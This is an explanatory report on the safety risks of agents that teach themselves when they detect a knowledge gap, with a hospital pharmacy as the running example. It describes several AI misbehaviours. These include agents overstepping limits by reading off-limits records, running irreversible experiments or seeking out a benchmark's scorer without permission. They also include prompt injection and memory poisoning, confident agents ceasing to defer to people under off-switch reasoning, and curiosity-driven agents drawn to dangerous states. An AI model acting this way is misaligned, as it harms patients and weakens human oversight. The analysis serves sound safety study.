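# Agents That Teach Themselves When They Notice They Are Ignorant: The Safety Risks

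## Background: how an agent turns a knowledge gap into action

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text, to choose and carry out actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. Agents often meet questions they cannot answer from their training. An agent can then guess, stop, ask someone, or try to find out for itself. The last option is self-directed learning, in which an agent searches, experiments or updates itself on its own initiative to close a knowledge gap. A knowledge gap is something the agent needs for its task and notices that it does not know. Self-directed learning can make agents more accurate and save their users work, but it also creates safety risks because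 it can lead agents to open sources, run trials and alter parts of themselves without anyone having asked.

Learning can change an agent's weights, context, memory or tools. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine the model's behaviour. The context is the text the model can read at a given moment, including its instructions, the user's question and the results of earlier steps. Memory is text that the agent stores from past tasks and reads again in later ones. Tools are programs the agent can call, such as a search engine or a database. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) describes agents in much the same way, but it counts memory as part of the context and adds architecture, the plan by which several models pass work to one another.

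Suppose a hospital pharmacy runs such an agent, and a nurse asks whether a patient who takes an antidepressant can start a certain migraine drug. The model has no reliable knowledge of how the two interact. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) reports a similar gap in MIND, a language model for psychiatry, which generally could not answer questions about drug interactions. MIND's developers mention further training on drug labels as a remedy, but they think most such questions depend so heavily on context that a clinician should answer them anyway. Other models may answer even when they lack the knowledge. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of medical reasoning models, lists wrong dosages and invented citations among their errors, and describes the models as often poor at estimating their own reliability.

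The agent gets from the nurse's question to an answer in five steps: it detects the gap, chooses a response, acquires information, absorbs it and acts on it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's ordinary working cycle as perceive, plan, act, reflect and learn, with learning coming after the results. When an agent has a knowledge gap, it has to learn partway through the task in order to finish it, often before any person has looked at the information it absorbed.

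### Detecting the gap

The easiest method is to have the model state its confidence ("I am 90% sure"), which needs no access to the model's internals and very little extra computing. But stated confidence is biased. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that models tend to give high, round figures and hedge less than people do. In their own experiments, with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

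Repeated sampling gives another signal. If the model is asked the nurse's question ten times and answers "safe" five times and "dangerous" five times, it is guessing. Answering "safe" all ten times shows only that it is consistent. The same answer can be worded in many ways, so researchers sort the answers by meaning and then compute the semantic entropy, H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Ten answers that agree give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives log 2, about 0.69. The method misses errors that the model learned firmly, because the model repeats them every time. Actions are also harder to sort than sentences. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries can return the same result, and that the same call can return different results once the environment has changed.

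Developers with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a small classifier that checks that activity for signs of error. Probes use little enough compute to run at every step, but Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can also judge actions in a long task.

The first sign of a knowledge gap often comes from outside the model, such as when a search returns nothing, a program crashes, or a database rejects a drug name. These failures are good evidence of a gap, but their absence is much weaker evidence that there is none. For example, an agent that enters the name of a similar-sounding drug will get a valid record for the wrong medicine.

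Missed gaps appear to be common in research agents. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the period, the population or the technical terms from complete research questions. They gave both versions to three deep research agents, which search at length and write a long report. All three most often showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Their answers to the incomplete versions served the original question less well. Yet in the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the cited sources supported the claims about as well as they did for the complete questions, so a user would see a well-sourced answer to a somewhat different question.

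Agents also search when searching cannot help. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without a search tool on a set of questions, half of which had no answer, such as who won a World Cup that had not yet taken place. Search raised the average share of answerable questions the models got right from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the average share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight each changed by less than six points. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in current models. The mechanism is still fairly clear. A search that cannot succeed adds text to the context anyway, and some of that text looks like an answer.

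A search is therefore poor evidence that an agent detected a gap in its knowledge. Under the grading criteria in *AdaSearch* (2025), an agent counts as reflecting on its knowledge only if it reasons about what it knows before deciding whether to search and states whether that knowledge is enough. In the pharmacy, an agent that misses a gap gives a confident wrong answer about a real patient, while one that sees a gap where there is none wastes time and needlessly exposes itself to misleading text.

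### Choosing a response

Many tests reward guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it has not learned. A guess has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" always scores zero. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini got 24% right and its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%. But o4-mini declined to answer only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. A model with higher accuracy can still guess often. In spring 2026 The Decoder reported results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%. On the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer 86% of the time instead of declining, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

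Abstaining avoids the false answer but leaves the nurse without an answer. Asking can mean requesting a missing fact or deferring, which is handing the decision to a person or trusted system. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In Anthropic's analysis of why Claude Code stopped, 35% of stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify vague requests, 12% to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% to seek approval. Anthropic adds that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

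Other agents rarely ask for clarification. When the research agents studied by Wen and colleagues did recognise that a question was incomplete, they usually stated an assumption and went on. In three of four conditions, those runs lost more quality than runs in which the agent noticed nothing, perhaps because agents tend to notice the larger gaps. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often fill in missing information silently. How an agent handles a given gap therefore depends partly on which model it runs on.

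How an agent fills a knowledge gap should depend on the kind of gap. Interactions between two drugs are published, so an agent can look them up, but only the patient or the nurse can tell it the patient's current dose or mention a herbal remedy that nobody recorded. Wen and colleagues argue that agents should learn to tell such gaps apart. Decision theory offers a measure for this choice, the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns something before choosing. The risk at this step is that the agent learns alone when it should have asked, and so takes over a decision that belonged to a clinician.

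There is still a strong case for letting an agent learn on its own. When OpenAI turned on web browsing for gpt-5-thinking, the model's rate of false claims on three tests of factual accuracy fell from 1.1% to 0.7%, from 1.4% to 0.8%, and from 3.7% to 1.0%. The largest gain came on the test where the model had done worst. Answering an agent's questions also takes time, and a nurse who has to answer six of them may save no time over checking the drug reference directly. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These figures suggest that people can step in less often without getting worse results, but they don't show that leaving the agent alone caused the success, because much else may have changed in those months, including the product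 itself.

### Acquiring information

An agent that searches reads what others have written, in this case a drug label, a journal article or an interaction database. Reading seldom changes anything in the world, and the danger lies mostly in the source. The source may be out of date or wrong, or an attacker may have planted text in it. Qi and colleagues warn that content retrieved from the web can hijack an agent and make it leak data or take actions that nobody intended. The source may also be off limits. An agent with a colleague's password can read records it should not read, and one of those records may be the most informative source available. The agent may then read it unless someone has set a source limit, a rule on where it may take information from. Sources can also disagree, which Lin and colleagues distinguish from plain ignorance because missing knowledge calls for more searching,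 while conflicting sources call for comparing them or passing the matter to a person.

An agent experiments by doing something to see what happens. The pharmacy agent could enter trial prescriptions into the hospital's ordering software and watch which combinations set off a warning. Experiments can answer questions that no document answers. But someone may fill a trial prescription, which would be an irreversible mistake, meaning an action that permanently removes some earlier options.

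Self-updating means that the agent changes itself to do better next time. It may write a rule into its memory, build a new tool, or assemble examples for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. An update usually uses what the agent found by searching or experimenting. It can also rely only on the agent's own reasoning, which is less reliable. According to Lin and colleagues, models without outside feedback often fail to correct their own reasoning errors, and they correct them better when someone shows them where the errors are.

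### Absorbing it

Gao and colleagues represent learning as f(Π, τ, r) = Π′, where Π is the agent before learning, τ is the record of what it observed and did, r is the feedback it received, and Π′ is the agent afterwards. They call an agent self-evolving only if the change persists and alters its later behaviour. How long a lesson lasts depends on where it is stored.

A label that the agent has just read stays in its context and affects its work until the current task ends. A false statement in the label can therefore do harm only through what the agent does or stores before then.

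An agent can use what it has stored in memory or built into tools in other tasks. People can read and delete the stored notes and code if they check them. Errors typically arise when the agent leaves out its uncertainty as it stores a conclusion. For example, it concludes that two drugs are "probably safe together at low doses" but stores "safe together at low doses", and a week later it treats the note as established fact while dealing with another patient. Lin and colleagues describe this problem, as well as entries that were true when stored but are now out of date. If several agents share the memory, they all receive the same error. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adds deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker gets a false entry into memory and the agent carries it from task to task. It also lists the risk that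 an agent that generates its own goals will drift away from its original ones.

A lesson is hardest to inspect or remove when it is stored in the model's weights, because fine-tuning on interaction data spreads its effect across a great many numbers and leaves no single line that a person could read or delete. Training meant to improve one skill can also change other behaviour, including how readily the model refuses harmful requests. An update gate, a check that a change must pass before it takes effect, is useful for memory and tools too, but it matters more for weights because the only later remedies are to restore an older copy of the model or train it again.

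### Acting on it

At the end of the loop, the agent tells the nurse what it found or, if the hospital has authorized it, places the order. Any earlier error now reaches the patient, and errors are more likely in long tasks. Lin and colleagues calculate that if each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a whole task succeeds about 90% of the time after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100. Real steps are not independent, because an agent bases each one on text it produced earlier, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't predict how often a particular agent will succeed.

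How much an error matters depends on whether anyone can undo it. Sending an email to the wrong person, for example, is harder to undo than opening the wrong file. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls on Anthropic's public service, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. Claude classified the calls, and almost half came from software engineering, where people can reverse far more than they can in a pharmacy. Deferring to a person becomes less useful as the agent takes steps that can't be undone, because a pharmacist can correct a proposed order but not a dose the patient has already swallowed.

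## Value of information: whether to search, ask or act

An agent gains from learning something only if the answer could change what it does. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, showed how to calculate this gain. He argued that probabilities alone cannot show how much an uncertainty matters, because that also depends on what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose.

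### The calculation

Let θ be the unknown fact, here whether the antidepressant and the migraine drug interact. The agent gives each possibility a probability, b(θ). It also has a utility function, U(a, θ), which puts a number on the result of taking action a when θ is true. An agent that has to choose at once takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it can expect

V(now) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(a, θ).

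If the agent first gets an answer y, it updates its probabilities to b(θ | y) and then picks the best action in the light of that answer. It does not yet know which answer will come, so it weights each one by its probability:

V(after) = Σ p(y) × [max over a of Σ b(θ | y) U(a, θ)].

The value of information is V(after) − V(now). Its net value is this difference minus the cost of getting the answer, and learning is worthwhile when the net value is positive. An agent with several ways to learn should pick the one with the highest net value.

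Suppose that recommending the migraine drug is worth +10 if the combination is safe and −10 if it isn't, and that recommending nothing is worth 0. (A real drug interaction could be far worse, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) The agent thinks the combination is safe with probability 0.6, so recommending the drug now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. An agent with perfect information would recommend the drug only when it was safe, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The information is worth the difference, 6 − 2 = 4. If searching reduces the payoff by 1 and asking the pharmacist reduces it by 2, searching has a net value of 3 and asking a net value of 2, so the agent searches.

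That assumes both sources are always right. If the search gives the correct verdict only 80% of the time, V(after) falls to 4, the information is worth 2, and the search nets only 1, so the agent should ask the pharmacist instead. At 60% accuracy, the information from the search is worth nothing, because a verdict of "dangerous" would leave the agent at even odds, with no reason to change its choice.

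### When free information cannot hurt

In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal agent. Whatever the answer is, the agent can still take the action it would have taken without it. Averaged over all the answers, that policy yields exactly V(now), the expected utility of acting without the information. Choosing the best action after each answer does at least as well, and strictly better if some answer would change the choice. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this proof for agents that can ask a user questions.

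The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The information costs nothing, in time or anything else.
- The agent updates by Bayes' rule, and its forecast of the answers it may hear agrees with its own beliefs.
- After learning, it still picks the action with the highest expected utility.
- Learning leaves the available actions and their payoffs as they were.

The result also holds only on average. True information can still lead an ideal agent to a bad choice in a particular case, for instance when a sound study produces an unusual finding by chance.

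Language-model agents often violate the second and third assumptions. Useless search results, which an ideal agent would ignore, sometimes misled the models that Xie and colleagues tested. Planted text that hijacks an agent breaks the third assumption more directly, because the hijacked agent no longer chooses by its own utility function. Experiments break the fourth assumption when they change the thing under study.

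### Asking the user

The calculation requires probabilities, and a language model has no explicit table of them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, prompt the model to assign a probability to each thing the user might want, or each disease the patient might have. For every candidate question, the model then predicts the likely answers and re-estimates the probabilities given each answer. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and it commits to an action once no question has a net value above zero.

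Dong and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. A correct guess among 100 animals earned 1 point, while a correct diagnosis among 15 diseases earned 10. When each question deducted 0.05 points in both games, the agent kept asking questions in the medical game for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it. The extra questions were appropriate because a wrong diagnosis forfeits ten times as many points. In 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and question penalty, the method matched or beat the best competing method, even though the researchers had tuned the competitors for each setting and had not tuned their own.

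The agent did badly when the penalty for asking questions was high. In one set of games with Gemini, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best competitor. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities should not expect to do worse than one that never asks, because it can always choose not to ask. The model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

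Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a similar system, REVOIR, which proposes several readings of a request and simulates how the user would answer a question under each. They tested it on household tasks in a simulated kitchen, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions in the same kitchen satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Nguyen-Hien's team also compared REVOIR with a variant that pursued expected information gain, which is how much its beliefs were expected to change, whether or not the change was useful. On ambiguous factual questions with the highest word limits, the variant asked 9.1 questions per conversation, compared with 5.6 for REVOIR, and gave slightly worse answers.

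Giving a model more time to think did not produce the same behaviour. With ordinary prompting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues infer that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer and did little to check whether it had understood the request.

REVOIR also asks less when the user can correct it afterwards. With those same word limits, the average number of questions fell from 5.6 to 2.6 once corrections were possible. Users made 1.3 corrections per conversation, and the answers were about as good. This is sensible for a chat assistant, where a wrong answer gets no reward and the user can correct it in a sentence or two. A pharmacy agent that reasoned this way about a prescription would be treating an irreversible mistake as an easy way to learn. The users in these tests were also language models, and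 they may have been too easily satisfied. In 7 of the 15 conversations that left human judges dissatisfied, the simulated user had accepted the answer.

### Searching, testing and stopping

When an agent gathers information by itself, it has to decide how much is enough. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) starts with a puzzle whose best solution is known. One of three boxes holds a prize, and the agent may check boxes before committing to one, but every check multiplies the prize by a discount such as 0.8. The best policy is to check the most likely box until one box's probability exceeds the discount, then commit to that box. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could reason its way to this policy but needed to be given the probabilities. It followed the policy in 94% of games when the prompt included them and in 23% when the prompt left them out. With its step-by-step reasoning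 switched off, it followed the policy in only 20% of games, even with the probabilities.

In more realistic tasks the agents relied on habits. In one task, an agent had to read a data file of unknown format. It could guess the format from the filename, run a test, or run the code and see whether it failed. Ding and colleagues varied the penalty for each option. After reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever earned reward, the agent always ran a test first, even when running the code straight away carried a smaller penalty. When the researchers gave it estimated probabilities for each format, it adjusted to the penalties, but its reward rose only slightly, from 0.259 to 0.268. A fixed habit can do nearly as well as a calculation when it suits most cases.

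Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained a model to recognise when it had enough information to stop asking questions. They generated conversations between a simulated doctor and a simulated patient, and looked for the point where a single answer sharply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis. They labelled the conversation up to that point "stop". They then replaced only the last question and answer with a less useful pair, so that the chance of a correct diagnosis fell below 30%, and labelled this version "continue".

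Before training, the model seldom chose to stop asking questions, however much it had learned from the conversation. Training on ordinary examples taught it to stop when a conversation grew long, regardless of what had been said. Training on the matched pairs made it more likely to stop right after the decisive answer. Its accuracy also rose from 57% to 85% on a separate test of telling sufficient conversations from insufficient ones. The full method, which also taught the model to write out its reasons, reached only 66% on that test, although it led the model to stop at better moments overall. The full method also helped on skin conditions absent from the training data, but by less. These were small models, and another language model made the diagnoses, so the results do not show how a current model would do with real patients.

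An agent gains little from asking good questions if it cannot use the answers to make better choices. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe et al., 2025) studied this with Collaborative Battleship, a version of the board game in which a "captain" hunts for hidden ships and a "spotter" who sees the whole board answers the captain's questions with yes or no. The captain has 40 shots and 15 questions. The researchers recorded 126 games among 42 human players and then had language models play on the same boards.

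They added three aids to the models. A program kept a large sample of boards consistent with the answers so far, and used it to choose the most informative question and the shot most likely to hit. The third aid was a rule for deciding between the two. The captain asks if 0.95 times the expected chance of a hit after the question exceeds the current chance. If the current chance is 40% and a question would raise it to 45%, the captain asks, since 0.95 × 45% is about 43%. If the question would raise it only to 42%, the captain shoots, since 0.95 × 42% is 39.9%.

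With all three aids, Llama 4 Scout, a weak model, beat the human players at Battleship in 82% of comparisons, up from 8%. It also beat GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of the cost. Better questions alone raised its targeting score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by only about 0.02. The large gains came from using the answers to choose shots and from spacing out the questions. Without help, the model asked nearly all 15 questions early, while humans and GPT-5 asked about eight and saved some for later. The calculation is unusually easy in Battleship because a short program can generate every legal board, whereas nobody can write a program that generates every way two drugs might interact in a particular patient.

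### Choosing experiments

Experiments often use the most resources of any way to learn, so choosing them badly wastes the most. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments in AI research. Each of eight tasks set an open-ended goal, such as selecting better training data for a language model, and allowed 40 hours on one specialised processor. The model under test described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each task served as the standard.

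Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, reaching the same results in less than half the computing time. The estimate is rough because it is based on only eight tasks, and the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident that the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Part of this skill is skipping experiments whose results the agent can already predict, since running them has no value to it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. The models closed about half the gap between a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the best accuracy that random variation allows. They were worse than the best human researchers at judging whether a result was real. Those researchers measured how much scores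 varied between identical runs, then disregarded any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it risked learning from results that were due to chance.

The scorer, the program that grades the work, was itself a valuable source of information. The model normally saw its score on a practice set after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld both the practice scores and the scoring method in four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. If the estimate is right, this information helps an agent as much as doubling its computing time. An agent that compares sources only by how much they help with its task therefore has a strong reason to look for the scorer, whether or not it is allowed to. TasteVal's designers kept the final test set out of the model's reach and had other models check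 the messages in both directions.

### When the agent's probabilities are wrong

An overconfident agent can make bad decisions with the same formula. Suppose the drug combination is safe in 60% of cases like this one, but the agent is 95% sure it is safe. By its own estimate, recommending the drug now is worth 9, and perfect information would add only 0.5. Searching lowers the payoff by 1, which is more than the agent expects to gain, so it recommends the drug without searching. This yields 2 on average, whereas searching first would have yielded 5. In this example, the agent stops searching once its confidence passes 90%, whether or not that confidence is justified. An underconfident agent searches and asks questions needlessly.

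Trusting a source too much can do harm even if the search is free. If the source is right 55% of the time but the agent treats it as infallible, the agent will recommend the drug whenever the source's answer is "safe". Its average result will be 1.5, compared with 2 if it had never searched. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because the agent has violated one of the theorem's assumptions by overestimating the source's reliability.

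Errors of this size are realistic. Ding and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B how confident it was in its answers to obscure factual questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used questions with known answers to fit a correction that replaced each stated confidence with the model's measured accuracy at that level. This reduced the gap to 0.029. Decisions improved much less. The average reward, which combined accuracy with a penalty for looking things up, rose from 0.283 to 0.293.

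Such a correction needs many past cases with known outcomes, and a pharmacy will have few for rare combinations of drugs. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate in a game of guessing animals but less so in a game of diagnosing diseases, which had ten times as much at stake. An agent's estimates may therefore be least reliable when accuracy matters most.

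### When the costs fall on other people

The calculation can be correct given the agent's utility function and still recommend something harmful. In the earlier example, the utility function subtracts 1 for searching and 2 for asking. Suppose the search sends patient details to an outside service, with a 2% chance of a leak that does 500 units of harm to other patients. The expected harm is 0.02 × 500 = 10, but the utility function leaves it out, so the calculation gives the same result as before.

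| Choice | Value the agent counts | Value with harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend now | 2 | 2 |
| Search, then choose | 5 | −5 |
| Ask, then choose | 4 | 4 |
| Recommend nothing | 0 | 0 |

Compared with recommending the drug now, searching has a net value of −7 when the harm is included, and asking has a net value of +2. The agent still searches because it leaves the harm out of its calculation. Better calibration about the drugs or greater skill at choosing searches would not correct this error.

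The systems built by Dong and colleagues and by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count only the burden on the user, such as the effort of reading and answering. Ding and colleagues penalize their agents for searches and tests, and TasteVal limits processor time. These are reasonable choices for games and benchmarks that affect nobody else. If developers carry them over to working agents, however, they favor searching over asking, because every question to a person counts against the agent, while a search that puts strangers at risk counts only as the fraction of a cent it costs to run.

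Developers could include the missing harm in the calculation, but the agent would then have to estimate how likely the harm is, and a small error could reverse its decision. In the example, searching beats asking only if the chance of a leak is below 0.2%. Few agents could tell a risk of 0.1%, which favors searching, from one of 0.5%, which favors asking. For rare and serious harms, a source limit that forbids sending patient details outside the hospital is likely to work better than relying on the agent's estimate, though it will sometimes block a safe and useful search.

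### When the agent is unsure what people want

So far the agent has known its utility function and lacked a fact about the world. It may also be unsure about the utility function itself. The patient might accept a small risk to get rid of the migraines, or the nurse might want a cautious answer whatever the odds. No drug label contains these preferences, so asking is much more valuable than searching.

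*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses the value of information to study when a machine would let a person turn it off. A robot is considering an action but does not know its value to a human, U. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a rational human lets it proceed only if U is positive and otherwise switches it off. The robot wants what is best for the human, so it gains by waiting and letting the human block a harmful action.

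The gain from waiting is the same quantity as before. If the action's utility U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, acting at once is worth 2 and waiting for the human's decision is worth 6, so waiting gains 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. They note the parallel with the theorem on free information, because the human's decision gives the robot information about whether U is positive. The result depends on the robot treating the decision as information. If it assumes the off switch is triggered at random, it learns nothing from waiting and has no reason to prefer it.

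The robot's confidence also matters when people can make mistakes. Suppose the human in the example makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is now worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, it waits only if e is below 0.05. In general, this robot defers when it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and they also find that the more certain the robot is, the more reliable the human must be for it to defer. As an example of justified disobedience, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

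Later work supports the role of uncertainty. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, though uncertainty does not guarantee that it will. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot refers so many decisions to the human that it is of little use. The original game assumes no penalty for waiting. If asking carries a penalty of 2, as it does in the pharmacy, an agent in the running example stops asking once it is more than 80% sure that its action is good.

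Self-directed learning complicates this argument for deference. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot's reason to wait shrinks towards zero as it becomes certain about what the human wants. An agent that studies a year of a nurse's past decisions will become more certain and so less inclined to ask. This does little harm if its conclusions are right, but if it is confident in wrong ones, it will see no reason to consult the nurse, who could correct it.

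## Curiosity rewards in games and simulated worlds

In the calculations above, a fact is worth learning only if it could change what the agent does. A curiosity reward drops that condition. It rewards the agent during training for meeting what is new or badly predicted, in addition to any reward for the task. Researchers use it mainly where success is too rare to learn from. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a virtual maze of nine rooms that gave a reward only for reaching the last room. Agents with that reward alone never reached it, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically ended up reaching it every time.

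### Rewarding surprise

Schmidhuber (2010), looking back on his own work, dates the first version of the curiosity reward to 1990. A controller chooses actions, a separate world model predicts their results, and the controller earns a reward whenever the prediction is wrong. This leads the controller to seek situations that the model predicts poorly. As the model learns from those situations, its errors and the reward shrink, so the controller gets "bored" and moves on.

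Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built a version for agents that see only images. At each moment it works as follows:

1. The agent receives an image x(t) and chooses an action a(t).
2. A forward model, f, predicts the features of the next image. The features, φ(x), are a list of numbers that summarises an image.
3. The agent acts and receives the actual next image, x(t+1).
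4. It earns r(t) = ‖f(x(t), a(t)) − φ(x(t+1))‖², the squared distance between the predicted features and the real ones.
5. Training adjusts the forward model to make this error smaller, and adjusts the agent to find situations where it is large.

The choice of features matters because an image contains many unimportant details that are hard to predict. Pathak and colleagues trained a second model to predict the agent's action from the images before and after it. Features that help with this prediction mostly describe things the agent can affect.

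Burda and colleagues ran this kind of agent in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games, and withheld both the score and the signal that a game had ended. With the features just described, the curious agents still outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, though they did worse than random play in some others. An agent also discovered 11 levels in Super Mario Bros. The researchers suggest that curiosity helps because designers lay out games so that players who look for something new also make progress.

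Burda and colleagues write that death is "just another transition" to such an agent. Their agents did learn to avoid it, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. This reason for caution is fragile, because a fatal error in a pharmacy does not return anyone to a familiar starting point, and its consequences may be unlike anything the agent has experienced.

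### The noisy TV

The curiosity reward fades only if the agent's model can improve. When an outcome is random, even a perfect model keeps making prediction errors, so the reward never runs out. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves.

Burda and colleagues tested the idea literally by putting a television in the maze and giving the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though in long enough runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The features based on the agent's own actions gave little protection, because changing the channel was one of those actions. An agent that controls a source of randomness can reward itself indefinitely without learning anything.

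Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, had already identified the problem and proposed rewarding the agent for improvement in the model's predictions. If the model's error in a situation is 10 before it learns from an observation and 7 afterwards, the agent gets a reward of 3. Observing static doesn't change the error, so the agent gets no reward. He tested this in a small world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random. The model's errors on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random, because the agent stopped spending time where nothing could be learned.

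Measuring improvement takes a lot of computation, because the system has to compare the model before and after each lesson. Later researchers therefore looked for a bonus that needed less computation and would not be inflated by noise.

### Random network distillation and the dancing agent

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons why a prediction can fail. The model may have seen too few similar cases, the outcome may be random, the model may lack the information or capacity it needs, or its training may have failed to find a good solution. Only the first is a sign that something is new. The paper's method removes the second and third by giving the model an artificial question with a fixed answer.

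The method uses two neural networks. The target network, g, starts with random weights and never changes. It turns each image into a list of numbers that mean nothing in themselves. The predictor network, ĝ, trains on the images the agent has visited and learns to reproduce the target's output. The bonus for an image x is

i(x) = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖².

The predictor makes larger errors on images unlike those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar image. The agent's total reward is e + i, where e is the reward from the game and i is the curiosity reward.

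Burda and colleagues tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player has to find keys and avoid deadly obstacles, often for hundreds of steps, before scoring. Their agent averaged 8,152 points. An otherwise similar agent with the older bonus, based on predicting the next image, averaged 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 4,753 for human players. The older bonus failed because of an unplanned version of the noisy TV problem. This version of the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next, and it kept moving back and forth between two rooms.

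The new bonus did not completely solve the problem. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) put an agent in a maze with a television it could watch at any time, and found that random network distillation still gave its highest bonus for watching. This is probably because static keeps producing images the predictor has never seen, even though the correct answer for each one is fixed. In 2025, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* described robust exploration around such noise as an open problem, and went back to rewarding learning progress.

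The agent trained with random network distillation also often kept interacting with things that could kill it once it had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in another game, Pitfall!. They suggest that the bonus for dangerous situations stays high because these situations are hard to reach and survive, and so are rare in the agent's past experience.

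Their decision to let the curiosity reward carry on into the next game may have contributed. Normally a game over ends the agent's future reward, and the researchers thought this could make a curious agent too averse to risk. With their change, dying only meant replaying a dull stretch. In tests with the curiosity reward alone, agents trained this way found more rooms. This is sensible in a simulator that anyone can restart. But the link between rarity and danger probably holds in many real records too. Pharmacists try not to dispense dangerous drug combinations, so a hospital's records contain few of them, and a bonus for unfamiliar prescriptions would tend to favour them.

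### Paying for knowledge

A separate line of theory, which deals with idealised agents of unlimited computing power, gives a precise account of what a curiosity reward should measure. Let b(θ) again be the probability an agent gives to each possible state of the world, θ. Its probability of making an observation y is then

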